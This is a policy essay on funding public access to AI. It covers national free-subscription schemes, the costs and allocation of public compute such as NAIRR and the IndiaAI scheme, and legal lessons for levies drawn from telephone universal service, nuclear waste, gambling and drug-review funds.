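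More than 29,000 people registered and started the course in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). That is about 5% of Malta's population of 574,250. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* later reported that about 32,000 people, or 5.6%, had completed it. Take-up seems to have slowed after a quick start, although the first figure counts people who started the course and the second counts people who finished it. The course may have put people off, or they may have been happy with a free version of ChatGPT. The figures don't show how many of the 32,000 already paid for ChatGPT.

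Malta's government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI, saying it is commercially sensitive. Illum reports that the responsible minister, Silvio Schembri, offered to show it confidentially to an opposition member of parliament. At the American list price, a year's subscriptions would cost $7.7 million for 32,000 people and $138 million for the whole population. Malta may have paid far less, since OpenAI gains tens of thousands of trained users who will have to pay or give up the service when their year ends. Without knowing the price, taxpayers can't judge whether they got a bargain or funded a free trial, so a public fund should not sign a contract that requires it to keep the price secret.

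Other schemes are narrower. Estonia has given nearly 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders free access to ChatGPT as part of a national experiment on how AI changes education, according to PCW Plus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. Schools can observe what pupils learn, so it is easier than in Malta to find out whether access helps. In July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). The limit controls the cost, but anyone who applies after it is reached has no entitlement.

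South Korea has started testing free AI for the public, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*. It has about 52 million people, 90 times as many as Malta, so it would be a much better test of whether a government can afford to serve everyone. A $20 monthly subscription for every South Korean would cost $12.5 billion a year, so the country has a strong incentive to use cheaper models or negotiate a low price.

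### A duty on companies to serve everyone

Malta's free year will end, and a later government may not buy another. Telephone regulators dealt with a similar problem through universal service obligations, which require companies to serve everyone, including unprofitable customers, on set terms. Often the whole industry pays into a pool that compensates the companies whose customers cost the most to serve.

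A universal service obligation for AI could require every large model developer to offer all residents a free service that met a public standard, such as the performance of the best model a year earlier. The largest companies already give away a basic service because it suits them. The law would stop them from withdrawing it, filling it with advertisements or leaving out people who speak a less common language. The obligation would need little public money, but paying customers would bear the cost through higher prices, as they would with a levy. Companies would have a reason to provide only the minimum, so someone would have to test the free service regularly.

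Only the biggest developers should have to offer free AI. Donner notes that Google and Meta can afford to do so because they control both the models and the apps people use, while smaller software companies pay a model provider for every token. Requiring every company to do the same would drive out the smaller ones and leave people with fewer vendors.

A fund could then concentrate on people whom the free services did not reach or serve well enough. If they made up 10% of American adults, and a year-old model cost about $18 per person (a thirteenth of $240), their AI would cost about $490 million a year. A 0.4% levy on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would cover it. Many of these people would also need a device, an internet connection or someone to show them how to use the model, and any of those could easily cost more than $18.

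## Obtaining computing capacity and sharing it out

An access fund that promises people a working model needs chips to run it on. It can buy its own machines, rent capacity from cloud companies, or give people vouchers to rent capacity themselves. Demand will probably exceed supply in each case, so the fund also needs a rule for deciding who gets capacity.

### Owning, renting and vouchers

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, gives a rough idea of what ownership costs. The government announced it in September 2023 and opened the full machine in Bristol in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million, or roughly $55,000 per chip for the whole installation, which is almost twice the price of the chip alone.

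Suppose a fund buys 1,000 chips at that price, keeps them busy 80% of the time for five years, and spends $4 million a year on electricity, staff and repairs:

hours used per year = 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 = 7.0 million

cost per hour = ($55 million / 5 + $4 million) / 7.0 million = $2.14

Renting 7 million hours at $2.50 an hour would cost $17.5 million a year, against $15 million for owning. Owning is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about 68% of the time and don't become outdated too quickly. If newer chips make them not worth running after three years, owning costs $3.19 an hour, which is more than renting.

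Canadian figures are more favourable to ownership. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's shared research computers, puts the full cost of one "reference GPU unit" at C$1,167 a year. It counts an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as about 12 units, so an H100 costs about C$14,000 a year, or US$1.15 for each hour it is available. This is an average over several sites, not a market price, but it suggests a well-run public system can undercut commercial rental prices.

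Public owners also tend to keep old machines. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free computing from government and company sources. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 chips of the H100 generation on NAIRR's federally supported machines, along with 472 V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Old chips are still useful for teaching and for small models.

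Renting takes weeks instead of years and leaves the cloud company with most of the risk of ageing hardware, but the supplier may raise its price or withdraw. NAIRR has relied partly on donated cloud time, and in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause", without giving a reason. Another donor, Voltage Park, promises one million H100 hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, which 1,000 chips would use up in six weeks. A fund that owes people a service should pay for its capacity under contract and treat donations as extra.

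Vouchers let users choose their supplier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), points out that some cloud services offer direct use of the hardware, which suits experts, while others come with ready-made tools for people who only want to build an application. Vouchers can pay for either. However, a fund that issues vouchers gives up the discount it could get by buying in bulk. When chips are scarce, sellers can also raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy.

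| | Owning | Renting | Vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest if the chips stay busy | Higher per hour, but nothing when idle | Highest, since small buyers get no discount |
| Speed | About two years | Weeks | Weeks |
| Loss from ageing | Falls on the fund | Falls mostly on the cloud company | Falls on the sellers |
| Dependence | On the chip maker, at each purchase | On the cloud company, at each renewal | Spread over several sellers |

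A fund with steady demand would do best to own enough chips for its quietest hours and rent the rest from at least two companies. A new fund should rent first, because it does not yet know how many people will use it.

### What public programmes offer now

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 company and non-profit partners, according to Jamison's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (2026). *The NAIRR Pilot*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, estimated the early pilot's capacity as equal to about 5,000 H100s. But projects could use only about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is a server, often with several chips).

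In September 2026 the NSF made NAIRR more permanent by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations centre (UC San Diego Today, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The money pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support. If it were spent on renting chips instead, $7 million a year would cover only about 320. NAIRR now stands for "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing" (Hoke, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, 2026).

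A separate $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If the hubs split the money equally and spent it all on machines at Isambard's price per chip, each would get about 180 chips. State governments, universities and companies may contribute more. Even so, the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who need such facilities and the cost of hardware are both growing faster than public investment.

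In Europe, countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. A 2024 amendment let it create AI Factories, which offer this capacity for AI training, and by October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites. India mostly leaves ownership to private cloud companies and pays up to 40% of the user's bill. California's CalCompute is still only a plan. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that first proposed it, but in September 2025 he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, that included it. SB 53 requires a consortium to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, if the legislature funds the work.

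| Programme | Capacity | Main users | Price | Wait or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips in January 2026, partly shared with other programmes, plus older chips and company gifts | Researchers, university courses | Free | Up to three months for a decision |
| Canada's national platform | Equal to about 1,600 H100s in 2025 | University researchers | Free | Granted 31% of the GPU time requested |
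| AI Factories (EU) | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Start-ups, smaller firms, researchers | Mostly free | Longer for bigger requests |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | About 6,500 chips in 2025, with a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | Researchers, smaller firms | Mostly free | Varies by type of application |
| IndiaAI compute scheme | About 38,000 chips on offer by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | About ₹65 (70 cents) an hour | Varies by provider |
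| CalCompute (California) | None yet | Planned for researchers and public-interest users | Undecided | Not open |

The rows are hard to compare because some include chips that a programme shares with others, and India's includes chips that companies have offered to rent out. Canada has the best figures on unmet demand. Its GPU capacity roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, but requests nearly doubled, so the share it could grant rose only from 21% to 31%. A fund should expect requests to rise with its capacity too, because people who had given up on applying try again when their chances improve.

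### What would have to change to serve everyone

Almost none of this capacity is open to the general public. A NAIRR project must involve AI research or teaching and belong to an eligible organisation based in the United States, so someone who wants help with a letter from the tax office does not qualify. Applicants write up to three pages, estimate the computing they need and show that their team is ready to start.

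A programme that now serves thousands of projects could offer a modest service to a whole population if it supplied answers from a shared model instead of letting everyone apply for chips. If India shared the full-time use of its 38,000 chips equally among 1.45 billion people, each would get about 14 minutes a year, which would be useful to hardly anyone. If the chips ran a shared model instead, and each produced 1,000 tokens a second by answering many people at once, everyone could have about 830,000 tokens a year, or 2,300 a day, which is several pages of text. The real figure would be lower because people mostly ask questions during the day, and a large model would produce fewer tokens.

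The model could be one that anyone can download. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends a public strategy for access to compute that covers running openly licensed models as well as developing them. No AI system has yet been formally recognised as a "digital public good", a label for open technology that serves development goals.

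Eligibility would have to depend on residence instead of the merit of a proposal, and people would need an answer in seconds. Research centres can tell users to resubmit a job after a weekend of maintenance, but a pupil with homework due on Monday cannot wait that long. Support would also have to change, because NAIRR's classroom scheme relies on an instructor or teaching assistant to solve most of the students' technical problems, and the general public has neither. Libraries and advice centres could provide this help if the fund paid them.

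### Dividing too few GPU-hours

Researchers and small firms will still need chips of their own, and for them the shortage is harder to avoid. Suppose 2,000 applicants each need 10,500 GPU-hours, or 21 million in total, but the fund's 1,000 chips provide only 7 million hours a year. Equal shares would give each applicant about 3,500 hours, too few to finish anyone's project. A lottery would fund about 667 projects in full and give the other 1,333 applicants nothing.

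| Rule | Who gets time | When it is the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The 667 projects that experts rate highest | Projects differ a lot in quality and experts can tell |
| Queue | Whoever applies first | Jobs are short and a delay does little harm |
| Lottery | 667 projects at random | Many projects are about equally good |
| Equal shares | All 2,000, with 3,500 hours each | Everyone needs a similar, small amount |
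| Price | Whoever will pay most | Users have similar budgets, or waste is the main problem |

#### Peer review and its costs

Most research programmes use peer review to allocate computing time. ACCESS, which allocates time on many NSF-funded computers, uses merit review to choose between requests when demand exceeds supply. At NAIRR, at least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful proposals to machines.

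If two experts reviewed each of the 2,000 proposals for two hours, the reviews would take 8,000 hours, more than four years of one person's full-time work. Canada needs over 100 volunteers to review its 702 applications. Reviewers may also favour established teams, since NAIRR's criteria include the team's experience with similar work. Peer review is worth the time for a few large grants, but not for thousands of small ones.

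Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their computing needs. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on what a project can request. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada finds that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then leave some of it unused. It considers their past use when deciding how much to grant.

The best rule for sharing out computing time depends on how much applicants exaggerate their needs. Canada reduces most awards instead of rejecting two-thirds of the applicants, so that everyone shares the shortage. If the 2,000 applicants really need 10,500 hours each, cutting every award to a third leaves all the projects with too little time to finish. If they need only 5,000, a fund that found this out could give 1,400 projects enough time to finish.

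A trial run is a good way to find out how much computing time a project needs. NAIRR has a start-up scheme that lets a team test one machine for up to three months, and it answers requests within two weeks. In the example, the fund could give every applicant 350 hours for testing, which would use a tenth of its capacity. The remaining 6.3 million hours would fund 600 projects in full. That is 67 fewer than under the lottery, but the fund could make up the difference if the trials showed that applicants needed just 12% less than they had asked for.

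#### When the other rules work better

A lottery is fairest when reviewers can reject bad proposals but cannot rank the good ones. Experts could remove the projects that would not work, and the fund could then draw lots among the rest, as the British Academy does for some small research grants. A lottery is a poor way to allocate a basic service such as an AI tutor, because nobody should lose access to it by chance.

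Equal shares suit teaching well. Dahan and colleagues describe a sample course in which 150 students each need 20 hours on a chip for a final project. At that rate, the fund's 7 million hours would serve 350,000 students.

Needs usually vary, however. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants need 500 hours each and the other 1,000 need 20,500 each, so that total demand is still 21 million hours. Funding every small project takes 500,000 hours, and the remaining hours fund 317 large ones. The fund completes 1,317 projects, almost twice as many as a lottery that ignored size would complete on average. This favours serving small requests first, but some of the most valuable research needs large allocations, so the fund should reserve part of its capacity for large projects.

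A simple queue would be unfair for annual grants. If applications arrived evenly through the year, the fund would run out of hours by the end of April, and people who heard about it in May would get nothing. Queues work better for sharing out unused time. Canada allocated 70% of its GPU capacity through its competition in 2025, and any researcher with an account can use idle time. Short jobs usually start sooner because they fit into smaller gaps in the schedule.

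Charging for computing time discourages waste, since few people pay for hours they will not use. But at India's rate, a project of 10,500 hours costs about $7,400, which a start-up with investors can pay but most students cannot. A fund could instead give each user an equal budget of credits and charge more credits at busy times. A student willing to wait until night would then get more computing from the same budget, and richer users could not outbid the student.

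### Letting users make the rules

Economists have studied similar problems in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share such a resource, a commons, can often manage it themselves for centuries without selling it off or handing it to the state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's eight principles for lasting commons to compute:

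1. Clear boundaries define the resource and its users.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
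8. Larger systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

EuroHPC fits the last principle, because national centres operate within a European body. According to Garrido-Merchán, however, neither EuroHPC nor NAIRR is fully a commons, because administrators rather than users decide who is eligible and how much capacity they get. NAIRR's new operations centre is to set up a user forum, where users will be able to complain but may not have a vote.

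A fishing community must leave enough fish to breed, but unused computing time is lost for good, so the main danger is that members reserve more than they use. Small penalties suit this problem. For example, a team that used only 40% of its allocation could have its next one cut, and lose its priority if it did the same again.

Self-government works best for a few hundred research groups that share a machine and know each other's work. Millions of people using a public chatbot would not attend meetings about it, but a panel of users chosen by lot could give them some influence if it had the power to change the limits and choose between models. Contributions are also a problem, because a fund for people who cannot afford AI should not expect them to contribute as much as they use.

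Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that public-compute cooperatives move the power to exclude people from investors to whoever designs the allocation rules. If a cooperative only hands out access to closed commercial models, its managers become the new gatekeepers. Lovén proposes combining public compute with open-weight models, so that users can take the model elsewhere. The argument is theoretical, and most people would still need somebody else's chips.

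### Misuse and tiers of access

Research programmes mainly check who their users are. A NAIRR applicant must list every team member's name, affiliation and role, including those of students. A few machines are open only to US citizens. Teams must also report on their progress and make their results openly available, and NAIRR lists the leaders of approved projects on its website. Dahan and colleagues give six criteria for reviewing research proposals, none of which concerns possible misuse of the results. Universities and the centres that own the machines may have their own rules.

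Requiring publication helps to catch people who hide what they are doing, but it increases the risk when the results themselves are dangerous. A fund should be able to waive the rule for work such as testing how well a model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

A project's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. CSET estimated that the early pilot's entire allocation came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. That is about a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An ordinary grant therefore could not train a leading model from scratch. But adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less computing, so a fund that checked only its largest users would miss most of the projects that might be dangerous.

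Wider access and tighter limits conflict most in a service open to everyone. Suppose a million people use a public model and 100 of them intend serious harm. An automatic check flags 90 of those 100 and 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people, so more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Banning everyone flagged would be a serious failure for a fund whose purpose is access, but ignoring the flags would let the 90 dangerous users continue.

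Tiered access reduces the conflict by making the checks depend on what a person can do with the service:

- Any resident can use a finished model that refuses clearly dangerous requests. The login only has to show that the person is eligible and has not signed up twice.
- Registered users who confirm their identity can run agents that act for hours on their own, with higher limits.
- Approved projects can modify models and use chips directly, provided they name their team, state their purpose and let the fund keep records of use.
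- Projects on sensitive subjects need a specialist review and a secure site.

With tiered access, a user who made a suspicious request would lose access to the higher tiers while a person reviewed the case, but would keep the basic service. A uniform filter would block people who study dangerous capabilities in order to prevent harm, but the fund could give them access to the sensitive tier.

Cloud companies are well placed to enforce the tiers. Garrido-Merchán cites research that describes them as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, since computing is easy to measure and to cut off. This also makes it easy for a company or government to shut out people it dislikes. Tiers fail once somebody can download an equally capable model and run it privately, so the fund should put its strictest checks on help that people cannot easily get elsewhere.

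### Sharing across borders

Most public compute is in rich countries. Dennis and colleagues list three things those countries could share with poorer ones: the resources for building AI, such as compute and training; access to finished systems; and the financial proceeds. Compute is flexible because recipients can use it to build models for their own languages or to run someone else's. Access to a finished system helps more people sooner, but leaves the important decisions with its developer. Cash lets a country buy either, or spend it on something it needs more.

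Dennis and colleagues compare a shared pool of compute with a subsidy. States could buy machines together, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, and agree on criteria for using them. Or a donor could pay for chips or cloud time for particular developers. A subsidy is faster and easier to adjust, but a pool gives its members more control, provided that poorer countries get a real vote and the host country cannot disconnect them at will.

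The same flexibility is a danger for the recipient, because a donor that can withdraw cloud access overnight could use the threat to influence how a country votes or whose equipment it buys. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among five difficulties. The others are that markets may spread AI without help, that the parties may have incompatible interests, that wider access may increase the risk of misuse or speed up a race between developers, and that leading states may refuse to share for strategic reasons. American export controls on chips are an example of such a refusal.

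A donor could reasonably require recipients to protect the chips from theft and to screen sensitive projects, which would make it safer to share more. A treaty or contract should list these conditions in advance and require long notice, perhaps two years, before the donor withdraws for any other reason. Hospitals and schools that rely on the service would then have time to find another supplier.

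In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, so it has no reliable source of money. A 1% levy on the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would take about two and a half years to raise that much. If all of it went to computing, the fund could buy about 40,000 chips and run them for five years, at the costs in the earlier example. That is roughly the size of India's scheme, but the fund would serve a population more than four times as large.

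Spending all of a fund's money on chips would probably be a mistake. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They consider basic digital infrastructure a promising, low-risk investment that donors could make immediately.

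## Giving the funds a legal basis and keeping them to their purpose

A court can strike down a levy because the wrong body set it or manages the money, and opponents of an American telephone levy have recently made both arguments. A fund that is upheld in court can still leave its money unspent or spend it as the industry prefers. Several older funds have had these problems, and their records suggest what to write into the law for an alignment fee or an access fund.

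### Why it matters whether the charge is a fee or a tax

A government charges a fee to cover the cost of something it does for the payer, or a cost the payer causes, and the total raised should roughly match that cost. With a tax, the government owes the payer nothing specific in return, so the law is usually stricter about who may impose one. In the United States, only Congress can impose a federal tax, and the bill must start in the House of Representatives, whereas an agency can set fees once Congress has authorised them. In California, a state tax needs a two-thirds vote in each legislative chamber, but a genuine regulatory fee needs only a majority. The EU can generally adopt tax measures only if all its member governments agree.

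Calling a charge something else does not avoid these rules. After the First World War, Britain's Food Controller made a dairy company pay twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk. The House of Lords ruled in 1922 that this was a tax, which only Parliament could authorise.

American judges disagree about how to tell a fee from a tax. In a 1974 case, the Supreme Court asked whether the payer receives a benefit that the rest of society does not share. By that test, a charge for inspecting a company's own model could be a fee, but a charge to fund published alignment research would be a tax, because everyone benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch prefers a broader test, under which a fee may also cover a cost that the payer imposes and others do not. An AI developer arguably imposes such a cost if its models create a need for safety research. The workshop's alignment fee would be a tax under either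 test, because it would fall on people such as shoppers buying bread, who impose no such cost.

A charge for universal access is also hard to defend as a fee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave three reasons for classing the telephone levy as a tax in 2024. The charge did not approximate the benefit to those who paid it, companies often passed it on to customers, and the money helped other people. All three reasons would apply to an AI levy that bought subscriptions for people who could not afford them. A legislature should therefore pass both charges as taxes.

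### The Supreme Court's ruling on the telephone levy

American phone bills already include a charge similar to the workshop's second one. Telecoms companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Most companies recover the cost through a separate line on customers' bills.

Congress set up the present system in 1996 but did not choose a rate. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls. The result, called the contribution factor, is that quarter's rate. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), prepares the estimates, collects the money and pays it out. The rate takes effect unless the FCC acts within 14 days of publishing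 it.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set the rate for early 2022 at zero instead of 25.2%, and then sued. It argued that the contributions were taxes, and that Congress could not let an agency levy taxes without a fixed rate or a cap. It also argued that the FCC had unlawfully handed its power to a private company.

The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the usual test applies to both taxes and fees, so Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a clear policy and clear limits. A numerical limit is not necessary, and would not be enough by itself. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion, but could not tell it to collect only what a tightly defined programme costs.

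The statute requires contributions to be "sufficient", which Kagan read as both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not meet the request by ordering 500 pizzas. The limit works only because the statute also defines what the money is for. The FCC may subsidise services that are essential to education, health or safety, that most residential customers already have, and that can be affordable. The FCC also appoints USAC's board, approves its budget and can change its estimates, so the company only gives advice.

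Gorsuch objected in dissent that the Court had never before let an agency tax people domestically unless Congress had set the rate. In his view, the statute places no real limit on the total because it only tells the FCC to consider those conditions, not to meet them all. NTU, a taxpayers' group, complains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Taxpayers* that the decision makes it harder to ensure that accountable politicians set taxes.

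A law creating an alignment levy could not safely copy the word "sufficient". Officials can estimate the cost of phone service for a known group of people, but estimates of the right spending on alignment range from nothing to a large share of GDP. Congress could avoid arguments over how much is sufficient by setting a rate in the law, such as 1% of AI revenue, which would also satisfy the dissenters.

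An access fund could borrow more from the telephone statute, whose conditions would probably exclude a premium AI subscription for now, because most households do not have one, but might allow a basic model. Separate provisions let the FCC fund "advanced" services for schools and libraries. The Court declined to rule on those provisions, so using them to buy AI tutors would invite another lawsuit.

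#### The second lawsuit

Consumers' Research soon made another argument. In *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Clement (2026) held for a Fifth Circuit panel on 15 October 2026 that the FCC had broken a 1945 law by creating USAC. That law requires an agency to get specific permission from Congress before setting up a corporation to act for it. The court cancelled the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025.

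The ruling directly affects only that quarter, and companies must still pay (Lide and Stokes, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*). But Lide and Stokes see no reason the same argument would fail against later rates, and Consumers' Research has challenged every one since the Supreme Court's decision. The FCC asked the full court of 17 judges to rehear the case on 30 November. The panel's ruling was due to take effect the following week, which the FCC said could disrupt the fund immediately (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*).

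The FCC chose a neutral non-profit, USAC, to protect the fund from politics, according to *Courts Invalidate USAC* (2026), a post on the industry consultant's blog POTs and PANs. The consultant finds the ruling hard to understand, because the FCC fully controls USAC. Congress could have avoided the problem in 1996 by adding one sentence to the statute to create the company. A law that sets up an alignment or access fund should name the body that will run it and list its powers.

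### A rising rate on shrinking revenue

The telephone levy's economic problem may be worse than its legal one. Companies paid less than 4% in 1998. USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists rates of 32.6% at the start of 2023 and 38.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* that the rate will reach a record 48.3% that quarter. A customer with $10 of interstate calls could then pay another $4.83 for universal service.

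Kagan and Gorsuch disagreed about how much the fund had grown. Kagan started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that the fund charged companies $7.4 billion that year in today's money, compared with $8.4 billion in 2024. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after inflation. He attributed only part of the rise in the levy's rate to a fall in the revenue it is charged on. But the rate had grown more than ninefold by 2025, and a doubling of spending would explain only a small part of that. Even on his figures, most of the increase must come from the fall in revenue, as people have moved from long-distance calls to internet services, which the FCC does not charge.

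The formula makes this worse. Companies bill customers for the levy and count the money as revenue, so the FCC subtracts the fund's costs from the revenue to avoid charging the levy on itself. It also allows 1% for unpaid bills, according to TLP's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026):

rate = costs / (0.99 × (revenue − costs))

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $7.22 billion and costs were about $2.0 billion, which gives 38.8%. If costs stay at $2 billion a quarter, the rate rises faster and faster as revenue falls:

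| Quarterly revenue | Rate |
|---|---|
| $8 billion | 34% |
| $7.2 billion | 39% |
| $6 billion | 51% |
| $4 billion | 101% |

When revenue halves, the rate triples. Higher rates also give customers another reason to switch to services that escape the levy.

The telephone fund fixes its spending and lets the levy rate change. An alignment fund can instead keep its rate fixed and award fewer grants in a bad year. An access fund that owes people a service cannot cut spending as easily, so its rate is more likely to climb as the telephone fund's did. If it relied on a levy on chatbot subscriptions, for example, the rate would climb as customers moved to AI built into phones and cars. The legislature should therefore review every few years which products the levy covers. Congress could still repair the telephone levy by extending it to other services, and Ramzanali lists expanding the fund among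 the ways to tax data-centre operators and cloud companies.

### Money for a nuclear waste site that nobody built

The US Nuclear Waste Fund had steady revenue but could not provide the service that nuclear power companies were paying for. Under a 1982 law, the companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and in return the Department of Energy was to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The fee brought in roughly $750 million a year, and would have come to about $10 a year for a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity annually.

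In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the underground store, but the state fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The department kept collecting the fee. The law required it to check every year whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, and it eventually reported that the fund might be anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. In November 2013, a federal appeals court in Washington called that range "absolutely useless" and ordered the department to propose a fee of zero. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014.

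The fund has since grown to more than $40 billion, mostly through interest. The government broke its contracts with the power companies, and taxpayers have paid them over $10 billion in damages because the courts would not let the government use the fund. Budget rules contributed to the failure. The fees automatically counted as government income, but the department could spend them only if Congress approved the money each year, in competition with all other spending. Leaving the money unspent made the deficit look smaller.

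An alignment fee would be vulnerable to the same lawsuit if the law tied it to the cost of solving alignment, because an honest estimate of that cost would have about as wide a range as the department's. The law should instead set a fixed rate for the fee, require a programme of work, and let the fund commit its income without an annual vote.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain first tried voluntary funding for work on gambling harm. From 2007, gambling companies had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment, but they could choose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went through one charity, GambleAware, which received about £50 million in 2023–24. The largest companies provided most of it and could change how much they gave every year. Some researchers refused the money because they did not want to depend on the industry they studied.

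In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a compulsory levy on gambling companies, but they did not use it for 20 years. Since April 2025, these companies have paid between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. Online betting and casino companies pay the highest rate. The levy raised about £120 million in its first year.

The government keeps the companies that pay the levy out of spending decisions by dividing the work among public bodies. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the levy. Half of the money goes to treatment (mainly through the health service), 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs the research programme with its usual expert reviewers, and gambling companies have no vote on which projects it funds.

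The gambling levy is probably the best existing model for an alignment levy, though it is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved the research. Researchers still depend on gambling companies for data on how people gamble online, just as alignment researchers depend on AI companies for access to the most advanced models. An alignment levy law should therefore also require the companies that pay to give the fund's researchers secure access to their models.

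### Drug-review fees and the question of capture

American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell their products. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, after companies and patients had complained for years about slow reviews. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

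The FDA hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken no more than 56,000.

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its new targets with the companies before Congress votes. The agency would have to lay off staff if the law lapsed, which strengthens the companies' position in the negotiations. Until 2002, the FDA could spend the fees on faster reviews but not on monitoring drugs after approval.

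The evidence on safety is mixed. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose from 3.1% for approvals in 1985–1992 to 3.5% for those in 1993–2000, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems than those approved at other times, but FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter is right, the deadlines caused the problems rather than the industry funding, since a company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

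An alignment fund should avoid having to renegotiate its levy every five years. AI companies could offer to support the levy's renewal if the fund moved its money towards research that also improved their products. An independent review every five years would be safer than an expiry date, because the levy would continue unless the legislature voted to end it.

The drug law has a rule worth copying, which lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum that rises with inflation. Without such a rule, a government could introduce a $300 million alignment levy, cancel $55 million of existing AI research and keep the savings.

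### Access funds that did not spend their money

Many poorer countries also charge telecoms companies to pay for rural networks and public internet access. In 2013, the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, studied 64 of these universal service funds and estimated that they had $11 billion unspent. More than a third had never paid anything out. The GSMA's members pay these levies and would like lower ones, but the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which advocates wider access, found the same problem. It estimated in 2018 that African funds had $408 million unspent.

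Brazil's fund collected about 20 billion reais from 2001 to 2016 but spent almost nothing on access, partly because its law was badly worded. The law allowed spending only on services that companies provided under public concessions, which in practice meant fixed telephones, while Brazilians were moving to mobile phones and the internet. The government also preferred to keep the money in its accounts, where it improved the budget figures. Congress did not widen the law until 2020.

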